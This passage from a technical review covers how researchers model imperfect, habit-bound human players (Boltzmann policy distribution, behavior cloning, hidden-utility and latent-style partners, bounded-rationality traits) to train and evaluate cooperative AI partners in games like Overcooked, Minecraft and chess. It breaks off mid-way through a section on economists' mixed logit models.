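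For chess, Jacob and colleagues started from Maia, the network that predicts typical human moves. Planning raised its accuracy from 53.2 to 54.3 percent on players rated about 1900, but only from 51.1 to 51.3 percent on players rated about 1100. In Go, accuracy on professional games rose from 57.8 to 58.5 percent. The researchers suggest that stronger players plan more deeply, so a model that plans describes them better. Letting the model stray too far from the cloned policy reduced accuracy, which fell to 47.4 percent for the 1100-rated players at the loosest setting they tried.

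These gains in accuracy were small, but playing strength improved a lot. Some settings predicted people better than the cloned policy and won more than 90 percent of games against it. In a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation, planning didn't clearly improve the predictions, but one setting predicted people as accurately as the cloned policy while scoring 1.4 times as much.

Jacob and colleagues also note that the weakest Maia models seem to play better than the people they imitate if they nearly always choose the move to which they assign the highest probability. They attribute this to training on many people, which averages away the mistakes peculiar to each one. The BPD is meant to learn exactly those mistakes, and planning can't restore them because it makes the model even stronger.

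*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) draws λ from a probability distribution to represent people of different skill. A modeler could also add human data to the BPD by replacing its even Dirichlet distribution with one centered on a cloned policy. Common mistakes would then start with a higher probability, and each person's actions would still update the forecast.

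### Building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) later compared several of these approaches in a much larger task. In *AssistanceZero*, they trained an AI assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. To train it, they needed a model of the person being helped, so they tested eight.

The data consisted of 18 games by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. Each person saw the finished house as a transparent blueprint and had to build it quickly. In half the games they worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player who couldn't see the blueprint helped them. A player could move, place a block, break one or do nothing. Counting each position and block type separately, a player had over 20,000 possible actions, though usually only a small fraction were valid at any moment.

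Two of the eight models used only the reward. One was trained with PPO and a bonus for randomness, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, and the other with AlphaZero, a method that learns through planning. The other six were three cloned policies and three piKL models built on them. In each group of three, one model learned from the games played alone, one from the games with a helper, and one from both kinds of game. The table shows the versions that learned from both.

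| Model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with helper | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Behavior cloning | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 42% | 95% |

The scores are easier to read as probabilities. On a geometric average, behavior cloning gave a person's next action a probability of 15 percent, piKL 14 percent, AlphaZero about 0.1 percent, and PPO about 5 in a million. Choosing at random among 20,000 actions would give it 50 in a million, a score of 9.9. PPO, the model closest to Boltzmann rationality, did worse than random because it concentrated its probability on efficient ways to build a house, and people acted differently.

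Behavior cloning predicted human players best but built far too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that its errors compound, because a small mistake puts the model in a situation that the recordings don't cover, where it makes a larger one. The piKL model, which adds planning, built at close to human speed, though its cross-entropy was slightly higher.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose c_puct partly to achieve that match, so it isn't an independent success. With c_puct set to 10, the model finished 60 percent of the house in five minutes, and its cross-entropy for people building alone was 2.28. At 50, it finished 36 percent and scored 1.91. They used 30, which gave the figures in the table. The tree search gives no probability to actions it never explores, so a single such action by a person would have made the cross-entropy infinite. To avoid this, they used an approximation that gives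 every action some probability.

### Memory in a cloned policy

Unlike the cloned policy in Overcooked, the ones in Minecraft were recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the game forward from one timestep to the next. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that such a network can represent a mixture of policies without anyone specifying them. If some people in the recordings build walls first and others start with the floor, the network can learn to identify each kind of builder from the game so far. The BPD's transformer makes the same kind of inference, but its range of possible people comes from a reward instead of from recordings.

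Memory did improve the predictions. Removing the recurrent layers raised cross-entropy for people building alone from 1.89 to 2.13, so the average probability assigned to the person's next action fell by about a fifth. Removing the previous action as an input had a larger effect, raising cross-entropy to 2.40. Much of the useful history in this task therefore seems to be very recent. Most people who have just placed a block in a wall will probably place the next one beside it, whatever their personal habits.

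The experiment doesn't separate this short-term continuity from lasting differences between people. Laidlaw and colleagues give both as reasons for using a network with memory, since an individual may not follow a fixed policy and different people may follow different ones. Only the lasting differences between people support the BPD's account of human error. The recordings also included only five people, so the network had few examples of how builders vary.

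The BPD was not among the eight models, so the Minecraft results don't show whether it would have come closer to behavior cloning or to PPO. They also don't show whether another group could replicate the Overcooked result, since Laidlaw led both projects and the two games are very different. They do suggest comparing the BPD with a stronger baseline, a cloned policy with memory. An experimenter could train recurrent cloned policies on one, four and twelve recorded games of Overcooked and compare each with the BPD on players outside the training data, with and without "stay". The aim would be to find how many recorded games a cloned policy with memory needs before it predicts players better than the BPD, which needs none.

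## Training an AI partner for people with persistent habits

An AI cook that predicts its partner is about to fetch a dish still has to decide what to do in the meantime. Researchers usually train it to make this decision by reinforcement learning. The AI plays many games with a simulated partner and gradually shifts toward actions that raise the shared score. The simulated partner's behavior largely determines which people the AI can work with afterwards.

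### Why practice with copies is not enough

In self-play, the simulated partner is a copy of the AI. Self-play has produced programs that beat professionals at several competitive games. When one player's gain is the other's loss, there is a strategy that guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, so an opponent's mistakes can't push the average below that minimum. Cooperative games have no such guarantee. If two cooks walk toward each other down an aisle, they pass safely when both keep left or both keep right, but collide when one keeps left and the other keeps right. An AI trained by self-play settles on one of these conventions and gets no practice with the other.

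Carroll and colleagues found that AI agents trained by self-play in the cooking game Overcooked scored well with copies of themselves but much worse with people. Agents trained with a model cloned from human play generally did better with people.

The failure can occur even when the partner makes no mistakes. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, ran self-play ten times from different random starting points and then paired cooks from different runs. In Coordination Ring, the average score fell from 287 with a copy of the same cook to 41 with a cook from another run. In Forced Coordination, it fell from 200 to 10. Each cook was skilled, but only at its own way of sharing the work. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, give an example of such a difference. When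 holding an onion in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, some of their self-play agents moved up, which starts a clockwise circuit, and others moved right, which starts a counterclockwise one.

A person may therefore differ from the AI's copy by following another convention, making mistakes, or both. The Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD) covers both kinds of difference in principle, because it gives equally good policies the same density, whatever their convention, and imperfect ones some density.

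### Best responses

A *best response* to a partner is a policy that earns the highest expected return with that partner. If the AI doesn't know whom it will meet, it can aim for the best average over a distribution p of possible partners:

$$\pi_{\text{AI}}^* = \arg\max_{\pi_{\text{AI}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_H \sim p}\big[J(\pi_{\text{AI}}, \pi_H)\big]$$

Here J(π_AI, π_H) is the expected return when the AI follows π_AI and the person follows π_H. Persistent habits make this problem different from one with independent errors. Suppose a person passes ten onions across a kitchen, each over the left or the right counter, and the AI has to choose a counter before it sees which one the person uses. If the person picks at random every time, the AI is right five times on average, whatever it remembers. If half of people always use the left counter and the other half always use the right, an AI without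 memory is still right five times on average. An AI with memory can guess the first time and then follow the person's habit, so it is right 9.5 times on average.

A Boltzmann-rational partner follows a single policy without memory, so the AI needs only the current state to choose a best response. If the person is modeled with the BPD instead, the AI could do better by remembering what the person has done.

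### Training with the Boltzmann policy distribution

Laidlaw and Dragan train the AI partner after they have trained the network that generates BPD policies. At the start of each game, they draw a latent vector at random, and the resulting policy controls one cook until the game ends. The AI controls the other. From the AI's point of view, the simulated person is just part of how the kitchen behaves. If the AI takes action a in state s, the probability of the next state s′ is

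$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H \mid s)\; p(s' \mid s, a, a_H)$$

where a_H is the person's action. This turns a game for two into a task for one, so ordinary PPO can train the AI. Only the AI's policy changes during training. The next game brings a new latent vector, and with it a kitchen that reacts differently to the same actions.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested each AI partner by pairing it with a human proxy, a policy they cloned from recordings set aside for evaluation. They used the same three layouts as in the prediction test and played 1,000 games for each starting arrangement of the two cooks. They tested the BPD partners with and without memory, along with a self-play cook, a best response to the Boltzmann-rational policy, a cloned policy, and a best response to that cloned policy.

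The best response to the cloned policy beat both self-play and the cloned policy on every layout, as Carroll and colleagues had found. Partners trained with Boltzmann rationality tended to do poorly. The BPD partners did consistently better than those and came close to the best response to the cloned policy, though they didn't always match it. Forced Coordination was one exception, which Laidlaw and Dragan suggest could be due to the BPD's slightly lower accuracy on moves other than "stay". They report the scores only in charts, with error bars for the variation between games. The bars are narrow because there were thousands of games, but they don't show how much the score would change if the same partner were trained again.

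The test favors the partner that trained with a cloned policy, because that policy and the proxy were built in the same way from different games in the same collection. The BPD partner trained without any human recordings, so performing nearly as well is a good result.

A cloned cook is also an odd stand-in for a person because it can get stuck in one place. Carroll and colleagues made their cloned cooks take a random action if they stayed in the same state for a while, but Laidlaw and Dragan did not. Part of an AI partner's score may therefore reflect how well it avoids situations where the cloned cook gets stuck, which would matter much less with a person.

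No real people played with the BPD partners. Laidlaw and Dragan note that scores with proxies correlated well with scores with people in the experiments by Carroll and colleagues. But *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested several AI partners with both proxies and real people, and gives less reassuring evidence. In a layout called Counter Circuit, the paper's new partner averaged about 107 points with a proxy, compared with about 110 for an older partner, yet the new one did significantly better with real people. The paper also found that the proxies' games cover only a small part of the range seen in human play. So the proxy test is good evidence that practice with the BPD beats practice with a Boltzmann-rational cook, but weak evidence about how a partner trained with either would adapt to a particular person.

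### Why memory brought so little

The BPD partners with memory did about as well as those without it, which surprised Laidlaw and Dragan. They suspect that the policies with memory were hard to train. When they trained one directly with PPO, it performed badly. They then gave the AI an extra input, the running summary of the game from the LSTM they had trained to predict BPD cooks. This made training more stable, though it still needed 1,000 rounds of PPO instead of 500. The summary may also have been less informative than it was for prediction, because the LSTM had learned from games in which both cooks shared a latent vector, and now one cook was the AI.

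Memory may also have helped little because an Overcooked player can see the whole kitchen. In the ten-onion example, suppose the AI can wait until the person heads for one of the counters, and each wait loses a tenth of an onion's value. Without memory, the AI waits every time and gets the equivalent of 9 onions. With memory, it needs to wait only once and gets 9.9, so the advantage of memory shrinks from 4.5 onions to 0.9.

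The choice of test partner may matter even more. A human proxy, like any cloned policy without memory, blends many players' persistent habits into independent errors, so an AI that can learn a partner's habits would have almost none to learn.

Games with cooks drawn from the BPD itself would help separate these explanations, because each of those cooks has lasting habits. An experimenter could also train a version of the AI that receives the cook's latent vector directly. If that version did no better than one without memory, seeing the kitchen must be enough. If it did much better, and the version with memory did not, the problem would be in the training.

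### Half-trained partners

The BPD is one of several ways to generate imperfect partners without human data. A popular alternative is Fictitious Co-Play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). As Yu and colleagues describe it, the method runs self-play many times from different random starting points and keeps the final policy and two earlier, weaker versions from each run. The AI then trains with a partner drawn at random from this collection for each game.

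The partner's network doesn't change during a game, so its mistakes persist. A half-trained cook that never learned to serve soup will keep failing to serve it. Partners from different runs follow different conventions, and the earlier versions add a range of skill levels. The AI gets no label for its partner, so it has to work out from the game so far what kind of cook it is playing with.

A half-trained agent makes mistakes about whatever its learning algorithm picks up late. There is no obvious reason why human beginners should make the same mistakes, but the overlap may still be useful. Zhang and colleagues trained an AI with self-play agents from early, middle and late stages of training, then fitted a classifier to identify the partner's stage from the AI's internal activity. When they applied the classifier to games with real people, the people it placed in the late stage reported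 the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the relationship was loose.

Every agent in the collection has trained to maximize the game's score. Yu and colleagues show why this can be a problem with a layout called Distant Tomato, in which cooks can make onion or tomato soup but tomatoes take much more walking. All the self-play agents learned to make only onion soup. When a person was filling a pot with tomatoes, an AI that had trained with these agents added onions, which made the soup worthless.

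The BPD could have the same problem. At the temperature Laidlaw and Dragan chose, a policy is much less likely if it loses even one point of discounted return. Someone who insisted on tomatoes would probably lose far more than that, so the AI might never train with such a cook.

### Partners with hidden rewards

Yu and colleagues propose a method called Hidden-Utility Self-Play, in which some of the simulated partners want something other than a high score. Each of these partners has its own reward function,

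$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = \sum_k w_k\, \phi_k(s, a_1, a_2)$$

where φ_k records whether a certain event happens, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the weight w_k sets how much the partner likes or dislikes it. The researchers draw the weights at random. They then train two cooks together, one to maximize the hidden reward and the other to maximize the game's score, until neither can gain much by changing its policy. The first cook joins the pool of partners.

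Different weights often produce the same behavior, so the method keeps only the cooks whose event counts differ most. The final pool has 36 members. Half have hidden rewards, and half pursue the ordinary score with a bonus for variety. The AI then practices with randomly chosen members.

The partner's hidden reward and policy stay fixed during a game. The AI never estimates the weights explicitly, but learns from practice which responses work with the behavior it sees. It doesn't matter whether a person carries tomatoes by preference or by mistake, since the AI should avoid spoiling the soup in either case.

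Yu and colleagues prove that some hidden reward can account for any fixed policy. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal. In practice, it matters more whether a short list of events can produce the habits that people have. Someone has to write that list for each new task. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, along with the computation needed to train so many partners.

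The researchers first tested the AI with hand-written cooks that weren't in the pool. In Distant Tomato, with a cook that only put tomatoes in pots, it averaged 278 points, while three AIs trained with score-seeking partners averaged between 16 and 23. The researchers then recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five layouts. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the AI partners by helpfulness, and they clearly preferred the one trained with hidden rewards. Next, the volunteers tried to score as highly as possible.

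With people trying to score highly, the new AI's advantage depended on how many ways of playing the kitchen allowed. All the AIs scored about the same in two simple layouts. In Many Orders, which has three pots and several recipes, the new AI and its human partners averaged 383 points, against 317 to 324 for the others. In Distant Tomato, only the new AI ever added a tomato to a pot that someone had begun filling with tomatoes, averaging 1.4 times per game. When people preferred onions, it scored 340 and the best of the others scored 344, so learning to help with tomatoes had barely lowered its score.

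### Styles as latent vectors

In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans Using Generative Agents* (2024), Yancheng Liang and colleagues introduced GAMMA, which generates new partners that resemble a population of trained agents. It trains a variational autoencoder on recordings of the agents' games. The encoder compresses a stretch of play into a latent vector, and the decoder predicts the agent's actions from that vector and the current state. Feeding a new vector into the decoder produces a new partner, which keeps that vector for the whole game.

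GAMMA's model closely resembles the network for the BPD, in which a latent vector also selects a policy. In the BPD, how often each style of play appears depends on its expected return and the base distribution, whereas in GAMMA it depends on how the agents in the recordings played. GAMMA's designer therefore chooses a population of agents instead of relying on a theory about which mistakes are likely.

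Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, build on this method and add an explicit way to recognize the partner. Their system, TALENTS, groups the latent vectors into clusters and treats each cluster as one style. During training, the AI receives the label of its partner's cluster, so it can learn a separate response to each style. With a new partner it has to infer the label, and it does this by keeping a weight w_k for each of the K styles. After each action a by the partner, it updates the weights in two steps:

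$$\tilde w_k \propto w_k\, p_k(a)^{\eta}, \qquad w_k \leftarrow (1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde w_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

p_k(a) is the probability of the action under style k, and η sets how strongly one action counts. If η is 1 and ε is 0, the update is Bayes' rule for a partner who never changes style. A positive ε returns a little weight to every style after each action, which lets the AI notice when the partner changes style. The AI then plays its response to the style with the most weight.

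For example, suppose there are two styles, and each gives its own typical action a probability of 80 percent and the other style's typical action 20 percent. A partner takes 30 actions typical of the first style and then switches to the second. Under Bayes' rule with η = 1, the two styles become equally likely only after 30 more actions. With ε = 0.05, the second style is more likely after three. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the simulated partner halfway through a game. The version with ε = 0 failed to adjust and scored less in the second half. TALENTS therefore relaxes the BPD's assumption that a person keeps one policy for the whole game, although each simulated partner in its training still keeps one style per game.

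Li and colleagues recruited 119 people online for a timed version of Overcooked with two recipes. Each person was assigned one of three layouts and played for four minutes with each of three AIs: TALENTS, GAMMA, and a best response to the original population. The researchers removed inactive players and people who failed attention checks. Their reported statistics imply that about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings. TALENTS scored significantly higher than the other two AIs, and people rated it higher for trust and smooth teamwork than the best response to the population.

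The AIs in this study had learned to act at every step of the game, which ran at ten steps per second, but people usually took only three or four actions per second. Li and colleagues slowed the AIs to match, so the AIs played the real games at a slower pace than they had trained at. The researchers say that slowing the AIs may also have hindered long-term planning.

TALENTS can still respond poorly to a partner whose style is unlike anything in the training data. Li and colleagues argue that it will do no worse than its response to the most similar style it has learned, but the theorem behind this claim only limits errors in predicting the partner's actions, and the best of several poor predictions can still lead to a poor response. TALENTS also did badly with simulated partners in Forced Coordination, scoring between 34 and 57 points depending on the training population, while the best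 response to the same population scored between 50 and 79. Many of the generated partners there were unskilled, and since neither cook can serve a soup alone, the AI rarely earned a reward to learn from.

### Studies with real people in 2026

Zhang and colleagues varied the kitchen as well as the partner. They trained self-play agents across a wide range of computer-generated kitchens and saved versions from early, middle and late in training. They then trained the final AI with these agents in the same range of kitchens. The AI also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires some idea of what the partner will do.

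Kang and colleagues gave each simulated partner a particular state to avoid. Their method subtracts a penalty from the partner's reward that grows as the game gets closer to that state, so the partner finds another way to make soup. It keeps this detour for the whole game, much like a person who always walks the long way around a counter. Some detours are so costly that the partner becomes useless. The method therefore chooses the state to avoid, s̃, with probability

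$$P(\tilde s) \propto e^{-\beta\, \Delta V(\tilde s)}$$

where ΔV(s̃) is the expected return the partner loses by avoiding it, penalty included. This is very close to the rule behind the BPD, applied to a limited set of habits. It also seems to help. In Counter Circuit, cooks from different training runs averaged 168 points together with this weighting and 119 when the method chose all the states equally often, although scores varied widely between runs.

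*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) takes a third approach. Its simulated partners are much like those in Fictitious Co-Play, with an added objective for variety, but it changes the AI. One part of the AI chooses among five or six "skills" based on how the partner has been playing, and another part carries out the chosen skill. An extra reward keeps the skills distinct.

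All three groups tested their AIs with people. The table compares their designs with those of the two earlier studies.

| Study | People | Layouts | Play with each AI | AI partners compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 60 | 5 | Free play, then play for points | Hidden rewards, Fictitious Co-Play, two others |
| Li and colleagues | 119 before exclusions | 3 | 4 minutes | TALENTS, GAMMA, best response to a population |
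| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 2 | 200 timesteps | Varied kitchens and partners, Fictitious Co-Play, four others |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 5 | 60-second games | Avoided states, Fictitious Co-Play, GAMMA, others |
| Ahmad and colleagues | 24 after exclusions | 5 | One session of about 20 minutes | Distinct skills, one older method with skills |

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the new AI scored significantly higher with human partners than the other five AIs did. Participants also rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. It had not trained in either of the two kitchens, while four of the others, including Fictitious Co-Play, had trained specifically in each. The researchers didn't test GAMMA or partners with hidden rewards.

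Kang and colleagues report that their method scored highest with people on all five layouts and had the fewest collisions per delivery. They did not tell participants which AI they were playing with, and they balanced the order of the AIs. Both research groups show their human scores only in charts.

Replacing the older method with Ahmad and colleagues' method raised the average score from 80 to 118 in Cramped Room, from 46 to 60 in Coordination Ring, and from 20 to 35 in Forced Coordination. They describe the improvements as 22 to 47 percent, but their averages for the five layouts show gains of about 30 to 75 percent. They report no margins of error for these averages, and the group was small.

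In each of these studies, the researchers trained or ran the competing methods themselves and found that their own method worked best. None included a partner trained with the BPD, so there is no direct evidence of how it would rank. The games also lasted only a minute or 200 timesteps, which leaves little time to learn someone's habits and benefit from knowing them. The higher scores may therefore come mostly from AIs that cope with many kinds of partner from the first move. That would fit Laidlaw and Dragan's finding that the BPD was useful for training even without memory.

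Zhang and colleagues show that an AI can learn something about its partner within a game. Their classifier identified a simulated partner's stage of training more accurately as the game went on. When they trained the AI without the task of predicting the next state, it scored lower with unfamiliar AI partners. Their AI trained for 3 billion timesteps, 30 times as many as Laidlaw and Dragan's partner with memory, which supports the idea that the earlier partner was hard to train. However, Zhang and colleagues say that their AI's internal summary captures a partner's general skill, such as whether they are a beginner, and not the details of what that partner is about to do. A habit such as always using the left counter is much more specific than a skill level.

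People also adapt, which makes scores hard to interpret. All the simulated partners described here keep the same policy for a whole game, but a person who wants a high score may give up a habit and adapt to the AI. Yu and colleagues included the period of free play for this reason. Evidence that the AI itself adapts has to come from its actions. Zhang and colleagues found such evidence in games with simulated partners. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the AI holds an onion, the upper pot needs one more onion, and the nearer pot on the right needs two. With a well-trained partner, the AI usually puts its onion in the nearer pot and leaves the partner to add the last one, but with a poorly trained partner it tends to walk to the upper pot and complete that soup itself.

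## Holding one named trait fixed instead of the whole policy

The AI that Zhang and colleagues trained could tell beginners from experienced players, but it did not pick up details such as which counter a player prefers. Skill level is a single number that affects how someone acts in every kitchen. A modeler could try to explain all of a person's repeated errors by choosing one quantity with a plain meaning, such as skill, assuming it stays constant for that person, and inferring it from their actions.

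The calculation resembles the one for the latent vector. If φ is the trait and π_φ the policy of someone who has it, then

$$p(\varphi \mid h) \propto p(\varphi)\,\prod_{i<t} \pi_\varphi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where h is again everything the observer saw before timestep t. The difference is in where the policies come from. In the Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD), the latent numbers acquire their meaning during training. For a named trait, the modeler writes down in advance how each value of φ affects behavior, usually with a formula that applies to any task.

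### A personal β

The simplest candidate is the inverse temperature β. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used it to fly a small quadcopter through a room where someone is walking. The robot assumes that the person at position x is heading for a goal g, and gives each possible step u the probability

$$P(u \mid x; \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}, \qquad Q(x,u) = -\|u\| - \|x + u - g\|$$

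Here Q is minus the total distance the person will walk if they start with step u. When the goal is far away, a one-meter step sideways makes the walk about a meter longer. At β = 10 per meter, this step is 22,000 times less likely than a step straight ahead. At β = 0.05, it is 95 percent as likely. A single sideways step is therefore strong evidence for a low β.

The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever the person moves. Between updates it evens them out slightly, so old evidence fades and β can drift. Fisac and colleagues call β "model confidence" and don't treat it as a fact about the person's rationality. A low value means that the robot's model is predicting this person badly, perhaps because they are heading somewhere the robot doesn't know about.

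A test of the method replayed 48 recorded walks by 16 people while a simulated quadcopter flew past. It compared a robot that inferred β with robots that fixed it at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew, all three robots did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill the robot didn't know about, the robot that inferred β kept farther from them than the other two robots did and still arrived sooner. When people went on to an unknown destination, it kept about the same distance as the other two and arrived several seconds sooner. The recorded people could not react to the robot, so the test doesn't cover walkers who step aside. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* is a 2026 paper in the same line of work.

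The quadcopter only needs a measure of how reliable its forecast is, and β provides one. But β can't represent a habit. A step to the left of the direct path adds as much distance as the same step to the right, so the two are equally likely at every β. Even after someone has swerved left around the spill ten times, the robot still assigns equal probability to left and right.

### A different β in each state

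In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) lets β vary with the state, so that a cook can be careful at the stove and careless in the aisle. If c(s) is the cost of passing through state s, a trajectory has the probability

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{s \in \tau} \beta(s)\,c(s)\Big)$$

The model calculates each person's own function β(s) from features of the state, while everyone shares the same costs. Once the observer knows β(s), a single policy again describes the person, so the errors are independent over time, even though the person makes more of them in some places. An observer who is still learning β(s) can conclude from a few collisions that this cook is careless in aisles, but not that the cook always turns the wrong way in this particular aisle.

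The formula uses β(s) and c(s) only as a product, so a muddy path with a cost of 3 and a β of ⅓ is indistinguishable from a dry path with a cost of 1 and a β of 1. Being careless in a place therefore has the same effect as lowering its cost, and the model oddly predicts that people will go there more often. Lerner points out that data from one person can't separate carelessness from cost, which is why the model needs several people with the same costs. The evidence so far is an informal check in which the method recovered the parameters of a simulated agent in a small grid. Lerner planned to compare the model with the BPD on Overcooked recordings from 88 people, but did not run the experiment.

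### A false belief about how the world responds

Someone can plan carefully and still repeat a mistake because they are wrong about what their actions do. A player who underestimates how fast a spacecraft falls will brake too late every time. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model such a person as nearly optimal in the world they imagine:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

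This is the maximum-entropy policy from Boltzmann rationality, except that T is the person's possibly mistaken belief about which state will come next.

To infer T, the researchers watch people perform tasks with known rewards. They then look for a T, and a Q for each task, that minimize

$$\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} -\log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2$$

The first sum is small when the observed actions are likely. In the second sum, δ_i(s, a) is the difference between the two sides of the equation for Q in task i, and ρ is the weight on these differences. Each task has its own Q because the goals differ, but all tasks share one T.

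The method needs to observe a person doing several tasks. If a pilot always flies to the same landing pad, the belief "every button takes me to the pad" explains everything they do. Watching them fly to other pads rules it out. In simulations, the inferred beliefs became more accurate with more tasks. The method also correctly identified a simulated person who steered a moving point as though inertia did not exist.

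The researchers then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 games with assistance and 45 without. The players crashed often, and their actions best fit a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. The assistant worked out where the player expected each button press to take the craft, then took the action that would bring the craft closest to that point under the real physics. With its help, people landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Asked to rate on a seven-point scale whether their intended actions were carried out, they gave an average of 5.25 with assistance and 2.75 without.

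This shows that the assistant helped, but it is weaker evidence that players really held the false belief. Assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30 percent, which would help anyone with limited reaction time, and the study did not test slowing the craft without using the inferred belief. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because the real one is too demanding.

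The belief hardly varied between players. The researchers trained each new player's assistant on earlier players' games, and a later fit to the new player's own games gave the same result. So when most people share an error, a named trait can predict it before a new person makes it, which the BPD can't do on its own.

### A limited planning budget

People who understand the world may still stop thinking too soon. In the model of Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, each decision has two steps:

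1. Person i draws a budget b, the number of steps they will spend planning, from their own distribution p(b | η_i).
2. They run a planning algorithm for b steps and choose an action based on what it has found.

The observer sees only the action, so the forecast averages over budgets:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_b p(b \mid \eta_i)\;\pi(a \mid s;\, b)$$

This takes little computation if the algorithm improves its answer step by step, because a search 20 moves deep completes all the shallower searches first.

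The person draws a new budget at every timestep, and only η_i stays constant. An observer who knows η_i therefore learns nothing more from past errors. The same mistake can still recur, because someone who usually looks two moves ahead will miss the same distant shortcut nearly every time they reach that spot. The observer can predict this. In Boltzmann rationality, the chance of a mistake depends on how much reward it loses, but here it also depends on how hard the better option is to find.

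The researchers first simulated five walkers in a maze who searched between 1 and 20 moves ahead. The budget model predicted 44 percent of their moves and a Boltzmann model 20 percent. The budget model had a large advantage because it had generated the walkers. The Boltzmann score is also strangely low, since guessing at random among four directions would be right 25 percent of the time.

The gains on human data were much smaller. In chess, the budget model predicted 44.2 percent of moves with a separate budget distribution for each band of player ratings. An alternative that fitted how closely the search keeps to typical human moves predicted 43.8 percent, and imitation without search predicted 42.1 percent. The third test used 948 games in which one person describes a color so that another can pick it out. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the listener would interpret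 a word. With budgets fitted by player skill, accuracy was 84.0 percent, compared with 83.9 percent for a Boltzmann version and 83.3 percent for a model that took every word literally.

In chess, the inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, which fits a personal trait. But they also rose with the opponent's rating and the time allowed, neither of which is a trait of the player. A budget inferred from fast games would be too small for slow ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) therefore lets planning depth vary between states for the same person and infers it together with the reward. Its depth measures were still associated with individual traits, so the way a person's foresight varies may be partly stable.

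### Giving in to temptation

Some errors recur because people change their minds. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model this with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward d days away by

$$\frac{1}{1 + kd}$$

With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so they plan to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, they take the $100 instead. The usual discount factor γᵗ never produces such a reversal.

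A "Naive" person doesn't foresee the reversal, while a "Sophisticated" one does. In the paper's example, Alice is Naive. She sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest path, which passes a donut shop, and ends up eating donuts. Beth is Sophisticated and takes a longer path to avoid the shop. Alice should make the same mistake wherever a tempting shop is on her way, including in a city where nobody has observed her.

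The model jointly infers the person's type, the value of k, how much they like each restaurant, how randomly they act, and which restaurants they believe are open. Alice passed up a nearer branch of the donut shop, perhaps because she didn't know it was open or because she preferred the other branch. Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain a walk like hers and 40 to explain one like Beth's. People mentioned false beliefs and preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the explanations similarly.

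In another test, 50 people saw someone choose donuts twice and the cafe once. Of these, 54 percent concluded that the person preferred the cafe, close to the model's probability of 59 percent. The reported margin of error was 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly divided. Agreement with human judges also shows only that the model's inferences match theirs, and both could be wrong about what someone wants. The researchers list finding a better standard as a priority.

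Recent papers model other traits. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes errors to imperfect memory, and *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) attributes them to biases in what people pay attention to. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) holds the goal fixed and infers how each person tends to act and how much effort they make. To isolate one cause, such models usually have to assume that others are absent. The memory model, for example, assumes that the person knows how the world responds to their actions, which Reddy and colleagues doubt.

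### Economists' mixed logit

Economists use a similar structure for repeated choices, such as how someone travels to work. In the *mixed logit* model, which *Bayesian nonparametric estimation and consistency of mixed multinomial logit choice models* (2011) sets out for this case, the utility of option j to person i on occasion t is

$$U_{ijt} = x_{ijt} \cdot \beta_i + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

The list x contains features of the option, such as minutes and price. The weights β_i are the person's tastes, drawn once from a distribution G, and ε is fresh noise on every occasion. The probability of a whole sequence of choices j₁, …, j_T is then

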